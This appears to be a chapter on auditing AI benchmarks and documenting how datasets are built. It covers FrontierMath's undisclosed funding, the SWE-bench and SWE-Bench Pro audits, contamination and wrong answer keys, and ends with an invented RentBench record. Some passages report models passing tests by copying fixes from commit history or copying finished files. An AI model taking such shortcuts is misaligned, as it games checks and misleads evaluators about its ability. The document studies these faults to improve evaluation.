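Epoch AI, a non-profit research organization, announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of unpublished mathematics problems that would take specialists hours or days to solve. The leading models then solved fewer than 2 percent of them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25 percent. The same day, Epoch updated its paper on the benchmark to thank OpenAI for its support, which earlier versions had not mentioned.

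OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems and could see most of them with their solutions, but many of the mathematicians who wrote them didn't know this. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, reported in January 2025 that six major contributors hadn't known about OpenAI's special access, and that most of them weren't sure they would have taken part if they had.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and he said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the o3 score was legitimate but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had done its own tests.

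A promise not to train on a benchmark doesn't rule out other uses of it. A developer that can see the problems can buy training data on the same branches of mathematics, or try several versions of a model and release the one that scores best. Neither requires bad faith, and both can raise the score without a matching improvement in the model's general ability. If the promise is verbal, outsiders also have difficulty interpreting it because they can't read its exact terms.

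In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public, and it scored about 10 percent. This doesn't show that OpenAI had trained on the problems. The released model differed from the one tested in December, OpenAI had probably allowed more computation in that earlier test, and Epoch used a newer and larger set of problems.

Epoch's main safeguard was to hold back the solutions to about 50 problems. If a model did much better on the other problems, this would suggest that access had helped. But a set of 50 can reveal only a large advantage. A model that solves 25 percent of problems this hard on average will solve eight or fewer of the 50 about 9 percent of the time, so a score of 16 percent on the held-back set could be bad luck. OpenAI also received the statements of these problems, and a developer with good mathematicians could work out the answers.

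Benchmark developers can avoid much of this trouble by refusing any contract that requires secrecy about who paid or who can see the items, and by telling contributors both facts before they start. They may lose the funding, and few other organizations will pay hundreds of specialists to write problems. Epoch continued to accept OpenAI's funding for Tier 4, a harder set of about 50 problems released in 2025. This time it disclosed both the funding and OpenAI's access, and withheld 20 of the problems from OpenAI.

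## Auditing a finished benchmark

An audit is a check of finished data by people who did not produce it. Even a carefully reviewed benchmark needs one, because some faults become visible only after many models have attempted the items. For example, OpenAI organized three large checks of the programming benchmark SWE-bench and its successors between 2024 and 2026, and after two of them it stopped recommending the version then in use.

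### From SWE-bench to SWE-bench Verified

Researchers built SWE-bench in 2023 from the public records of 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts with an issue, which is a bug report or request that the project's developers later resolved. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. Grading software then runs two groups of tests that the model can't see. The tests in one group fail on the old code and pass once the problem is fixed. The others pass both before and after the fix, so a failure there means the model has broken something else.

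The tests come from the pull request in which the developers submitted their own fix. The developers wrote them to check that particular fix, so a different but equally good one may fail. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had asked why a function ignored a setting called "copy". To pass, a model had to add a warning that the setting was obsolete, using the exact words the developers had agreed on in a discussion the model could not read.

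OpenAI worked with 93 experienced Python developers to find tasks with vague issues or tests that would reject valid solutions. For each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, three developers independently rated from 0 to 3 how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three gave a 2 or 3 or reported another major problem. This removed 68.3 percent of the tasks. From the roughly 540 that remained, OpenAI kept 500, including as many of the most time-consuming ones as possible, and called the result SWE-bench Verified.

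GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, raised its best score from 16 percent on the original benchmark to 33.2 percent on the new one. Part of the rise came from easier tasks, as the share that would take a developer more than an hour fell from about 22 percent to less than 10 percent. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the review removed many tasks that no model could fairly be expected to pass.

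### The audit of February 2026

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9 percent, only six points higher than six months before. To find out whether the remaining failures were the fault of the models or of the tasks, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4 percent).

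In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow because they required details of the developers' fix that a correct solution did not need. One task comes from Pylint, a program that checks Python code. The issue was a request for Pylint's diagram tool to show the types programmers had declared for their variables. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", which is not named in the issue. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails because the test file crashes before running any tests.

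In another 26 tasks, the tests were too wide and checked for things the task hadn't asked for. For example, the developers of SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three separate problems with one function in a single pull request. The task based on it describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so models often fixed the one described and failed on the other two. The remaining seven tasks had various other faults.

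The 59.4 percent applies only to the 138 audited tasks. OpenAI had chosen them because o3 did not solve them consistently, and tests that reject correct solutions are a common reason for that. The other 362 tasks should have far fewer such tests, since o3 solved them consistently. If the reviewers were right about the 82 tasks they judged faulty, at least 16.4 percent of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified were faulty. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the share at 5 to 10 percent, partly because three people had checked every task.

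The true share could be well above the minimum, because the audit was poorly suited to finding tests that are too weak. If a model's incomplete fix passes a weak test, the task looks solved and never reaches the auditors. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, is some evidence that this matters. Project maintainers reviewed models' fixes, with the original human fixes included for comparison, and would have turned down many fixes that passed the tests. They may have objected to style or maintainability as well as to errors, so their refusals can't be counted directly as weak tests.

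A strict removal rule can't fully compensate for poor starting material, which may help explain why so many faults survived a review in which any one of three people could remove a task. As an invented example, suppose that 600 of 1,000 tasks are faulty, and that each reviewer independently notices 55 percent of the faulty tasks and wrongly objects to 10 percent of the sound ones. The review removes all but about 55 of the faulty tasks, but it also removes about 108 sound ones, so about 16 percent of the remaining tasks are faulty.

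If no honest solution could pass the 82 tasks, the highest fair score would be 83.6 percent. The best model's score was already within three percentage points of that.

### Evidence of contamination

Some of the answers were also in the models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 points to its score. The tests for one of these tasks, from the website framework Django, required a new option called "edit_only" that the issue did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added an option of that name in about version 4.1. This evidently came from later documentation, although a model can sometimes guess a name from a project's conventions.

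OpenAI then looked for contamination more widely. It gave GPT-5 each task's description, human fix and tests, and had it question three other models for up to 15 turns to see what they could recite. A judge model rated how much they revealed. Where the evidence of contamination looked strong, another judge checked that GPT-5's questions had not given away the answer.

All three models could recite material from at least some tasks, but some of the published examples are stronger evidence of training on the tasks than others. Given only the identification number of a Django task, Gemini 3 Flash produced the description and the exact change to the code, which would be hard to do without having trained on them. GPT-5.2 was given a short hint and described a fix of only a couple of lines, which a good programmer might work out from the hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from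 Astropy, an astronomy library, word for word. But the human fix deleted that comment, so the model could have learned it from the old version of Astropy without seeing the fix.

OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model could recite, so nobody can subtract the effect of memory from the scores. The 31 nearly impossible tasks only partly show how large that effect is, because memory can also help on fair tasks.

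### What Scale AI added to SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the vendor Scale AI, until better ones were available. OpenAI had found fewer and milder cases of contamination in SWE-Bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified. The Center for AI Safety also moved its public dashboard to SWE-Bench Pro, as it explains in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

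*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks in three sets. The public set has 731 tasks from projects with copyleft licenses, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. The researchers expected this condition to discourage AI developers from training on the code. Another 276 tasks come from private code that Scale bought from start-ups. Scale keeps the remaining 858 secret to check later whether models have overfit to the public set.

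Scale's annotators took several steps to prevent the faults OpenAI had found in the original SWE-bench. They rewrote each issue and filled in missing information. They also added a list of requirements based on the tests and, where necessary, an interface listing the names of the functions and classes the tests use. A task like the Pylint one would therefore have included the name "get_annotation". Software engineers built a working environment for every project, ran the tests several times on the human-written fix to check that they passed reliably, and removed tests that were too broad or unrelated to the task.

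Adding the requirements and interface raised the share of public tasks that GPT-5 solved from 8.4 to 25.9 percent, and the share that Claude Opus 4.1 solved from 8.2 to 22.7 percent. Deng and colleagues attribute the difference to tests that would otherwise have rejected valid solutions, but some of it probably comes from the tasks becoming easier. In their sample task, which adds Google Books as a source for the Open Library catalog, the requirements name the files to change and the function to write, so the model doesn't have to find the files or design the function.

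Each added requirement also creates another chance for error. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* cites an Open Library task whose description asked for a single space where the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions exactly would fail.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro it had made five months earlier. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter analyzed the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two groups then examined the flagged tasks separately.

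In one review, AI agents with access to the code ran the tests and studied how models had failed. They could look at nearby code to see whether a competent programmer would have inferred an unstated requirement. After several independent passes, a researcher read the agents' summaries and made the final decision. The review found 200 broken tasks, 27.4 percent of the public set.

In the other review, five experienced engineers judged each task. They formed an opinion from the description, the tests and the human fix before seeing the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30 percent.

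Both counts leave out any faults in the 445 tasks that the filter passed, because nobody examined those tasks in depth. If 5 percent of them were faulty, including them would add about 22 tasks and raise the engineers' figure to 37 percent. The filter probably missed weak tests more often than overly strict ones, since it relied partly on records of failed attempts. Reviewing a random sample of 60 of the 445 would have given at least a rough estimate of how many faulty tasks the filter missed.

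The engineers may also have objected to sound tasks. They saw only tasks that the filter had flagged, and if they knew this, they may have expected to find something wrong. Mixing in some unflagged tasks would have shown how often they objected to ordinary ones.

OpenAI had a reason to want SWE-Bench Pro gone. Its Codex agent with GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on the benchmark in a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, against 64 to 84 on the other tests in that ranking. But OpenAI had itself recommended SWE-Bench Pro, and it had earlier found fault with SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped create. Outsiders can also check the public tasks.

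### How models passed broken tasks

By the time of the audit, the best models solved 80.3 percent of the public tasks. If 30 percent of the tasks were broken and no model could pass a broken task, the maximum score would have been 70 percent.

The best model must have passed many of the broken tasks. It passed 587 tasks, a score of 80.3 percent. The agents counted only 531 sound tasks, so at least 56 of the passes were on broken ones. The engineers counted 482 sound tasks, which raises that minimum to 105.

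Weak tests, which OpenAI calls low-coverage tests, are the simplest explanation. In one Terminal-Bench task, for example, an agent must recover lost changes to a website and merge them into the main version, but the test checks only the files' contents. Copies of the finished files are in another folder, so an agent can pass by copying them over without merging anything.

But weak tests probably can't explain all of the passes. The engineers most often chose low coverage as the label for 9.4 percent of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. Even if the best model passed all of those, it must also have passed at least 36 tasks with a different main fault. The agents found weak tests in 4.1 percent of the tasks, or 30, which leaves at least 26 passes on tasks with other faults.

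A model may still pass a strict test by guessing the right function name, particularly if the project names its functions consistently, or by remembering the fix from training. It may also find the fix on the computer where it is working. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-Bench Pro in mid-June because some models copied solutions from a project's commit history, the record of every change to its code. When Epoch AI runs the older benchmark, it deletes all history after the date of the issue and blocks internet access, as described in its *SWE-bench Verified*. These steps remove the easiest way to copy a fix and leave the tasks unchanged.

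Scores also rose less steeply than the audit suggests. OpenAI writes that models went from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. The lower figure matches Scale's result for GPT-5 at medium effort with a $2 spending limit per task. Without that limit, the best model in Scale's paper scored 43.6 percent. GPT-5 at high effort scored 25.9 percent with the limit and 41.8 percent without it, so much of the apparent progress may reflect a larger budget.

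Datacurve, which publishes a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, also checked how accurately SWE-Bench Pro's tests graded solutions. It reports 8 percent false positives, where a wrong solution passed, and 25 percent false negatives, where a correct one failed. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* puts the combined errors at roughly a third of the attempts reviewed, so both figures are presumably shares of all attempts. If so, the true success rate in those attempts was 17 points higher than the score. The same correction can't apply to the best models in OpenAI's audit. They failed fewer than 20 percent of tasks, so the tests could not have wrongly failed them on 25 percent.

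### What happens to scores and rankings

Removing or repairing faulty tasks usually raises scores, but the ranking of models often changes little. The clearest evidence comes from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that an agent completes through a computer's command line. Each task had received an average of three hours of human review. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, still found defects in 28 tasks (31 percent), using automated checks and a language model as a judge. They released the repaired set as Terminal-Bench 2.1.

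The scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points. The rank correlation between the old and new results was 0.958, where 1 means the order did not change. That is high, but one agent's rank could still have changed a lot. If one agent had climbed six places and the six it overtook had each dropped one, the correlation would have been 0.963. A buyer choosing between two similar agents should therefore not rely on the overall stability of the ranking.

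The faults also affected scores less than the choice of agent program did. Moving the same OpenAI model from one agent program to another lowered its score by up to 29.9 points, and a larger budget for each task closed the gap. Auditing the tasks can't correct for this, so a leaderboard also has to hold the agent program and budget constant, or at least report them.

*What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) studied unstated names in more detail, using SWE-Milestone, a benchmark of 98 larger programming tasks. In 25 of the tasks, at least one test depended on a name or file path that was neither stated in the description nor possible to infer from it. Groups of tests with such a dependency failed in 80.6 percent of runs, compared with 48.4 percent for similar groups without one. Harder tasks could explain part of the difference, so Ding also took solutions known to be correct and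 removed one unstated name from each. The tests then failed to compile in 126 of 128 cases, so the missing name alone was enough to cause failure.

The overall ranking again held after the affected tests were removed, but scores within individual projects shifted. The faulty tests had favored agents that tended to reproduce the names the original developers chose. Whether that comes from memory or from a good sense of naming conventions, it isn't the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. Ding also looked at four other benchmarks. A third or more of the tasks had this fault when their descriptions came from release notes or a model's summaries, but almost none did when people had screened the tasks or written them to fit the tests.

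The largest audit so far covers 168 benchmarks and 34,285 tasks. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 read each task's instructions, tests and reference answer and list any faults with supporting evidence. Their system, Auto Benchmark Audit, reported a major fault in 25.7 percent of tasks. The share was 13 percent in mathematics and 14 percent in coding, but about 42 percent in both medicine and safety, where grading often relies on rubrics and model judges.

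These are a model's findings, and some are wrong. When people checked 56 of the major faults, they fully confirmed 73 percent and at least partly confirmed 91 percent. If that 73 percent held for all the major faults, the share of tasks with a major fault would fall from 25.7 to about 19 percent, but the check covered only 12 well-known benchmarks. The agent also misses faults. It found 14 of the 21 problems that Terminal-Bench's maintainers had independently listed in their tasks, even though it had records of models' attempts at the tasks.

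After Wang and colleagues removed the faulty tasks, average performance rose by 9.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6 percent on Terminal-Bench 2, and some models changed rank. This is weaker evidence than a rerun on repaired tasks, because wrongly removing sound tasks can also raise scores. Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 sound tasks. If an auditor wrongly removes 10 of the 30 it failed, its score rises to 78 percent. An auditor who has read the failed attempts could easily make this mistake. Wang and colleagues tested for it and concluded that failures were not causing the additional findings. Repairing the tasks, as Buchanan and colleagues did, avoids most of the problem because a model still has to solve them.

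### Humanity's Last Exam

The main risk in a question-and-answer benchmark is a wrong answer key. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from about 1,000 specialists, who competed for $500,000 in prizes. The organizers accepted only questions that leading models had failed, which raises the share of wrong keys. Reviewers then checked the questions in two rounds, but they did not have to verify an author's full reasoning if that would take more than about five minutes. Many of the questions need far longer, so reviewers often relied on the author's word.

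In July 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for science, examined the text-only chemistry and biology questions. It used a literature-search agent to look for evidence about each answer and had experts check a sample of the results. It estimated that published research contradicted about 30 percent of the answers. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the listed answer was oganesson. Physicists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, which decay in about a millisecond, and chemists expect the element would be solid and fairly reactive. A chemist could reasonably argue that it isn't a noble gas, or that it doesn't count as part of the Earth.

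The organizers responded with their own expert review of biology, chemistry and health questions and reported a disagreement rate of about 18 percent. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier one, which measured conflicts with published papers that can themselves be wrong. The organizers measured how often experts disagreed with the answer key, on a somewhat different set of questions. Even at the lower rate, a model that always agreed with the experts would lose about 18 points on those subjects.

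The organizers have since started HLE-Rolling, a version they can keep correcting. Other researchers have produced HLE-Verified, which *BENCHGUARD* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites as an example of organized revision. Because there are now several versions, a score on "Humanity's Last Exam" means little unless whoever reports it names the version.

### How to run an audit

An auditor should examine both the items that look suspicious and a random sample of the rest. Checking the suspicious items finds the most faults for the effort, and checking the random sample lets the auditor estimate how many faults the search missed. Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, of which 120 look suspicious, and experts find that 70 of the 120 are faulty. They then check a random 80 of the other 380 and find four faulty, or 5 percent. This suggests about 19 faulty tasks among the 380, for a total of 89, or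 18 percent of the benchmark. Because the sample is small, the true figure could be anywhere from about 15 to 23 percent.

Tasks that every strong model fails are suspect, as are tasks that weak models pass more often than strong ones. The auditor should also check successful attempts, especially very short solutions or ones that mention details missing from the task, because these can reveal weak tests and leaked answers. Wang and colleagues compared audits with and without records of models' attempts on several benchmarks. Audits without the records found, on average, only 53 percent of the major faults found with them.

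A language model can do the first screening cheaply. Tu and colleagues audited 50 complex bioinformatics tasks with five models for less than $15, and together the models found 83 percent of the faults that experts had identified. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, their system found 12 faults that several rounds of human review had missed, and the benchmark's creators confirmed all 12. But when the best single model worked from the task materials alone, only 58 percent of its reports on that benchmark's faulty tasks were at least partly right. A specialist therefore has to confirm each fault before anyone removes a task.

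Reviewers should record their own judgment before they see the model's report or anyone else's opinion. OpenAI's engineers did this in the SWE-Bench Pro audit, though they could see the tests and the human fix from the start. It would be better for reviewers to read only the task description first and write down what a correct solution must do, just as a first reviewer should solve a question before reading its key. Suspicious items and randomly chosen ones should also be mixed in one list, so that reviewers don't know which to distrust.

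The reviewer should note each fault's type and severity and the evidence for it. The type matters because some faults make models look worse than they are and others make them look better.

| Fault | Example | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Test too narrow | Pylint's tests need a function name that the task omits | Too low |
| Test too wide | SymPy's tests cover two problems that the task omits | Too low |
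| Misleading instructions | The task asks for one space and the test requires two | Too low |
| Weak test | An agent copies finished files instead of merging them | Too high |
| Wrong answer key | A key that experts in the subject reject | Too low, unless models share the mistake |
| Broken environment | The task calls for a program that the computer lacks | Too low |
| Leaked answer | The project's history contains the fix | Too high |

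Errors in a benchmark's tests can cancel out in the average score. If a model fails 10 tasks because the tests are too strict and passes 10 others because the tests are too weak, its total is right, but 20 of its results are wrong. Another model with the same ability would score higher if it were better at guessing the names the tests expect or more inclined to take shortcuts.

After the review, the auditor should rescore every model twice, once without the faulty tasks and once with repaired versions of them. The first rescoring needs only the existing results. The second requires running the models on the repaired tasks, but it keeps difficult subjects that the benchmark would otherwise lose. The decision to remove or repair a task has to come before anyone sees how it affects the ranking. Otherwise an auditor who favors a model could, even unintentionally, choose the version that suits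 it. For the same reason, it helps if the person making the final decisions sells neither a competing benchmark nor any of the models.

The corrected benchmark needs a new version number and a list of every change with the reason for it. The old version should remain available so that others can repeat earlier results, and scores from different versions should not appear in the same column. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should have an audit trail with the audit's results, the hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset. A published description of a faulty hidden test can help the next model pass it, so a benchmark with secret items can give the full list of faults to an independent auditor and publish only the number of each type.

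## Documenting construction so that outsiders can check it

An auditor who finds a wrong answer key needs to know how it got through review, because the same cause may have let other errors through. The finished items seldom show this, so the auditor has to rely on records the benchmark's builders made at the time and are willing to share.

### What published papers leave out

The best evidence on how much people document comes from academic research on language processing. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), by Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, covers 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025 in the field's main conferences and one journal. The researchers counted the 2,667 annotation tasks in these papers separately because one paper may use several groups of annotators.

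Papers reported where the annotators came from in 90.4 percent of tasks, their expertise in 86.5 percent and the number of items they labeled in 86.0 percent. Researchers released guidelines for only 34.1 percent of tasks, and their papers mentioned annotators' language proficiency in 24.0 percent and training in 18.7 percent. A reader may therefore learn that graduate students labeled 5,000 tweets, but not what rules the students followed or whether they had any training.

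To get these figures, 12 researchers filled in a form with 26 fields for each of 72 tasks in 41 papers. At least two people read each paper, and they settled disagreements by discussion or with a third reader. The team then had six language models fill in the same form. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the answers the readers had agreed on 79.9 percent of the time, about as often as two human readers had matched each other (79.2 percent). The team used that model to fill in the form for the 1,603 papers.

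These rates show only what papers report, so a paper that never mentions training may still describe work by well-trained people. Readers agreed closely on whether a paper reported pay but less closely on whether its guidelines were available, so the 34.1 percent is a rough figure. The team found the papers by searching titles and abstracts for 34 terms such as "human evaluation", which may favor papers that take annotation seriously. Commercial training data usually comes with no paper, so outsiders probably know even less about it.

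In 2022 the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs most of these venues, introduced a checklist that asks authors about their data, annotation and ethics. To test its effect, Kunilovskaya and colleagues scored each task by dividing the number of details reported by the number that apply to it. The average score rose steadily from 2018 to 2021, rose a little more in 2022 and then grew more slowly than before. They found no evidence that the checklist immediately and substantially improved reporting.

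Reporting improved over the period. The share of tasks with released guidelines rose from 20.1 percent in 2018–2021 to 39.8 percent in 2022–2025, and the share with reported training rose from 12.9 to 21.0 percent. But the improvement began before the checklist, and NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, had introduced a similar one in 2021. Four years of data on either side of the checklist's introduction are too few to show how reporting would have developed without it.

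Part of the rise in the score may also come from how the team calculated it. The team instructed the model to count education as reported whenever a paper called its annotators experts. Between the two periods, the share of tasks with such annotators rose from 19 to 37 percent, and the share with "reported" education rose from 22 to 47 percent. Using more experts could therefore raise the score even if papers described them no more fully.

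A checklist that authors fill in when they submit a paper also comes too late to recover details that nobody recorded. If the project manager has left and the vendor has deleted the chat, the authors can't reconstruct who attended which training session.

### What the documentation standards cover

Researchers have proposed several standard ways to document a dataset. The best known is *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018). It borrows from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its properties and test results. Creators answer questions about who paid for the dataset, who collected it and what they were paid, what errors it contains, and whether they kept the raw data. They should read the questions before they start and answer them as the work proceeds. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organizations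 require a datasheet for every training dataset they admit to their registries.

Gebru and colleagues state that a datasheet is not meant to track versions or to prove what a dataset contains, which limits its use in an audit. A datasheet alone won't show the buyer of 5,000 medical preference labels whether a doctor chose them, and the buyer has no test as quick as measuring a capacitor and comparing the result with its datasheet.

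Other proposals cover the people involved in more detail. *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) proposed a standard description of language datasets. The current version, Tech Policy Lab's *Data Statements Guide III* (2024), has 17 parts, one of which describes the annotators' ages, first languages, relevant training and other characteristics. That part also covers the people who wrote the guidelines, whose assumptions can affect every label.

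*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) contains 25 questions about paid annotation. They cover the exact instructions, how the team tested the wording, what annotators earned, how annotators could contact the team, and how their individual answers became the final labels. A client could put most of these questions to a vendor unchanged, but none of the 25 covers how many people reviewed an item or what happened to rejected items.

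Díaz and colleagues also explain why a record should describe annotators' backgrounds even when a task seems objective. They cite a study in which people were asked whether a text stated a particular medical relation. Medical experts wrongly said yes more often than other people did, because they already knew the relation was true and read it into the text. A reader told only that "medical experts" had labeled the data would probably trust it more.

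Free-text answers are hard to search or compare. *Croissant* (2024) addresses this with a file format that describes a dataset in a way software can read. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (Jain, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) adds fields to the format for the annotation process, the platform, the annotators and the number of labels per item. Most of these fields still hold free text, so software can find the description of the annotation process, but someone has to read it to judge whether the process was good.

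NeurIPS now requires such metadata for datasets submitted to its Evaluations and Datasets Track. According to *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026), reviewers will see a flag on any dataset without it, and authors can check their files with a validator. The validator confirms that a file is complete and correctly formatted, so a file that reports three labels per item will pass even if one person supplied all three from rented accounts. NeurIPS hosting rules exempt submissions that consist of a working environment or program, so some tests of AI agents may not need the metadata.

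MLCommons (2026), the consortium behind the Croissant format, announced version 1.1 in February. The new version can record where data came from in a form that software can follow. It could reasonably hold the detailed histories described below, but somebody still has to collect them.

Two further proposals rate documentation rather than only asking for it. In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues scored 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria, such as whether domain experts took part and whether users can report faults. They gave each benchmark 0, 5, 10 or 15 points per criterion. They found that most benchmarks did not report the statistical significance of their results or make those results easy to replicate.

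Averages can hide a serious gap, though. Subtracting the criteria for the other stages leaves 18 of the 46 for documentation. A benchmark could get full marks on 12 of these and none on the other six, including the one on how it was built, and still average 10, which Reuel and colleagues consider reasonably good. The scores also depend on what developers publish about their own benchmarks.

*Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025), by Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, argues that datasheets are too open-ended to measure quality. It proposes DataRubrics, which covers ten aspects of a dataset, including its guidelines and quality checks. The person or language model applying it must give a reason and a reference to the text for each judgment. The paper's comparison gives *Datasheets for Datasets* no credit for quality assurance, which seems harsh, since Gebru and colleagues' datasheet includes questions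 about known errors and whether anyone validated the data.

The researchers' own trial of DataRubrics shows how difficult it is to judge a dataset from its paper. Experts used DataRubrics to annotate 100 papers submitted to NeurIPS, and other experts corrected their work. When the researchers rechecked 100 of these annotations with the help of GPT-4.1 mini, 26 percent were still wrong. Many of the mistakes were about whether people or models had annotated the dataset. If specialists with the whole paper can't reliably tell who or what annotated a dataset, a clearer scoring scheme can help only so much, so authors need to provide better information.

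### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some documentation of training data, but much of it is available only to regulators. Since August 2, 2025, companies that release new general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training content. They must also keep technical records of where their training and testing data came from and how they selected and cleaned it, and provide these records to regulators on request. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. For models released before August 2025, companies have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

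The Act is more specific about annotation in high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Jain and colleagues point to its Annex IV, which lists labeling procedures and data cleaning in the required documentation. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but that year the EU's legislators agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

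California's AB 2013, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI offered to Californians to post a summary of their training datasets on their websites. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the data, whether the developer bought or licensed any of it, the types of labels, and any cleaning or other processing. The law applies to systems released or substantially modified since January 1, 2022. It counts fine-tuning and testing by the developer as training, so it can cover purchased preference labels and test questions.

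A developer could probably satisfy much of this with a general statement that it bought ratings of chatbot answers from several vendors and removed inconsistent ratings. Neither law makes the developer publish its guidelines, its agreement scores or the error rate in a random sample. A client that wants an auditable dataset therefore has to require these records in its contract with the vendor.

### The record an auditor needs

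Each field should allow an auditor to test something that could be wrong. A field that permits no check mostly adds to the paperwork.

| Field | What to record | Check it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor, funding and access | Who paid, who made the items, who could see them and from what date | Whether a funder's model does better on items the funder could see |
| Roles and head counts | The number of people in each role, and anyone with two roles | Whether different people wrote and reviewed each item |
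| Recruitment, training and pay | Entry tests and attempts, training dates, pay rates, time limits | Whether faults are more common among untrained or hurried people |
| Guidelines | The full text and date of every version | Whether an item follows the rules in force when someone made it |
| Tools and AI use | What the rules allowed and what contributors declared | Whether answer keys repeat a known chatbot's mistakes |
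| Item history | Authors, reviewers, edits, votes and times | Fault rates by person, and edits made after the last review |
| Rejected items | The text, the reason and who rejected it | Whether some reviewers reject far fewer items than others |
| Labels before adjudication | Every person's own label or answer | Whether the reported agreement is right, and how disputes ended |
| Agreement and samples | The measure, sample size, date and who drew the sample | Whether the sample covered the whole dataset |
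| Known faults and versions | Each fault, its correction and the date | Which published scores depend on a faulty version |

Information about funding and access is easy to record, and leaving it out can do lasting damage, as the dispute over FrontierMath showed. The dates of access matter because a developer that gained access to the items only after releasing a model can't have used them to train that model.

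Rejected material is easy to lose because nobody plans to use it. Jain and colleagues give the example of DICES-350, a set of safety ratings for chatbot conversations. According to its metadata, the creators recruited 123 raters and removed 19 for low-quality work. Many datasets disclose less, but an auditor would also want the removed ratings, to check whether those raters were careless or held minority opinions that a dataset meant to reflect diverse views should have kept.

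Most of this information already exists in the software that contributors use, which must record who submitted what so that they can be paid. The main extra work is to export it in a consistent form before the project closes. The client should receive its own copy with each delivery, because a vendor can go out of business, as Sama is doing, or lose its records.

A vendor can also falsify a record, so the auditor should compare entries from different systems. For example, if the review log contains 1,500 reviews averaging 20 minutes each, the payroll should show about 500 paid hours of reviewing. If it shows 120, either the reviews were shorter than logged or people worked without pay.

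### A specimen and a hidden fault

The following record describes RentBench, an invented benchmark of 500 questions on renting a home in England.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Funding and access | A housing charity paid for the work. No AI developer has seen the questions. |
| Roles | 20 authors, 8 first reviewers, 1 senior reviewer for disputes |
| Recruitment and training | Housing lawyers with at least three years' practice; four-hour training session on March 5 |
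| Pay | Authors $80 an hour; first reviewers $15 per draft |
| Guidelines | Version 1.0, March 2. Version 1.1, May 4: answers follow the law in force on May 1. |
| Tools | Legal databases allowed; chatbots forbidden |
| Review | One first reviewer answers each question before opening the key |
| Rejected drafts | 300 of 800: 170 wrong keys, 100 ambiguous questions, 30 off the subject |
| Answers before adjudication | Reviewers' own answers matched the key on 470 of the 500 questions (94%) |
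| Acceptance sample | 60 questions from the first delivery of 250, checked on May 1; 2 faulty |
| Known faults | None at release on June 15 |

This looks like a well-run project. A lawyer reviewed every question, reviewers rejected more than a third of the drafts, and the client's sample had few faults. The charity could truthfully publish all these facts.

An auditor now draws 100 of the 500 questions at random and has housing lawyers from outside the vendor answer them without the answer key. The lawyers find 12 faulty questions, far more than expected from the client's sample. The auditor lists the 12 by topic, author, guideline version and first reviewer, and finds that one reviewer, R5, approved nine of them.

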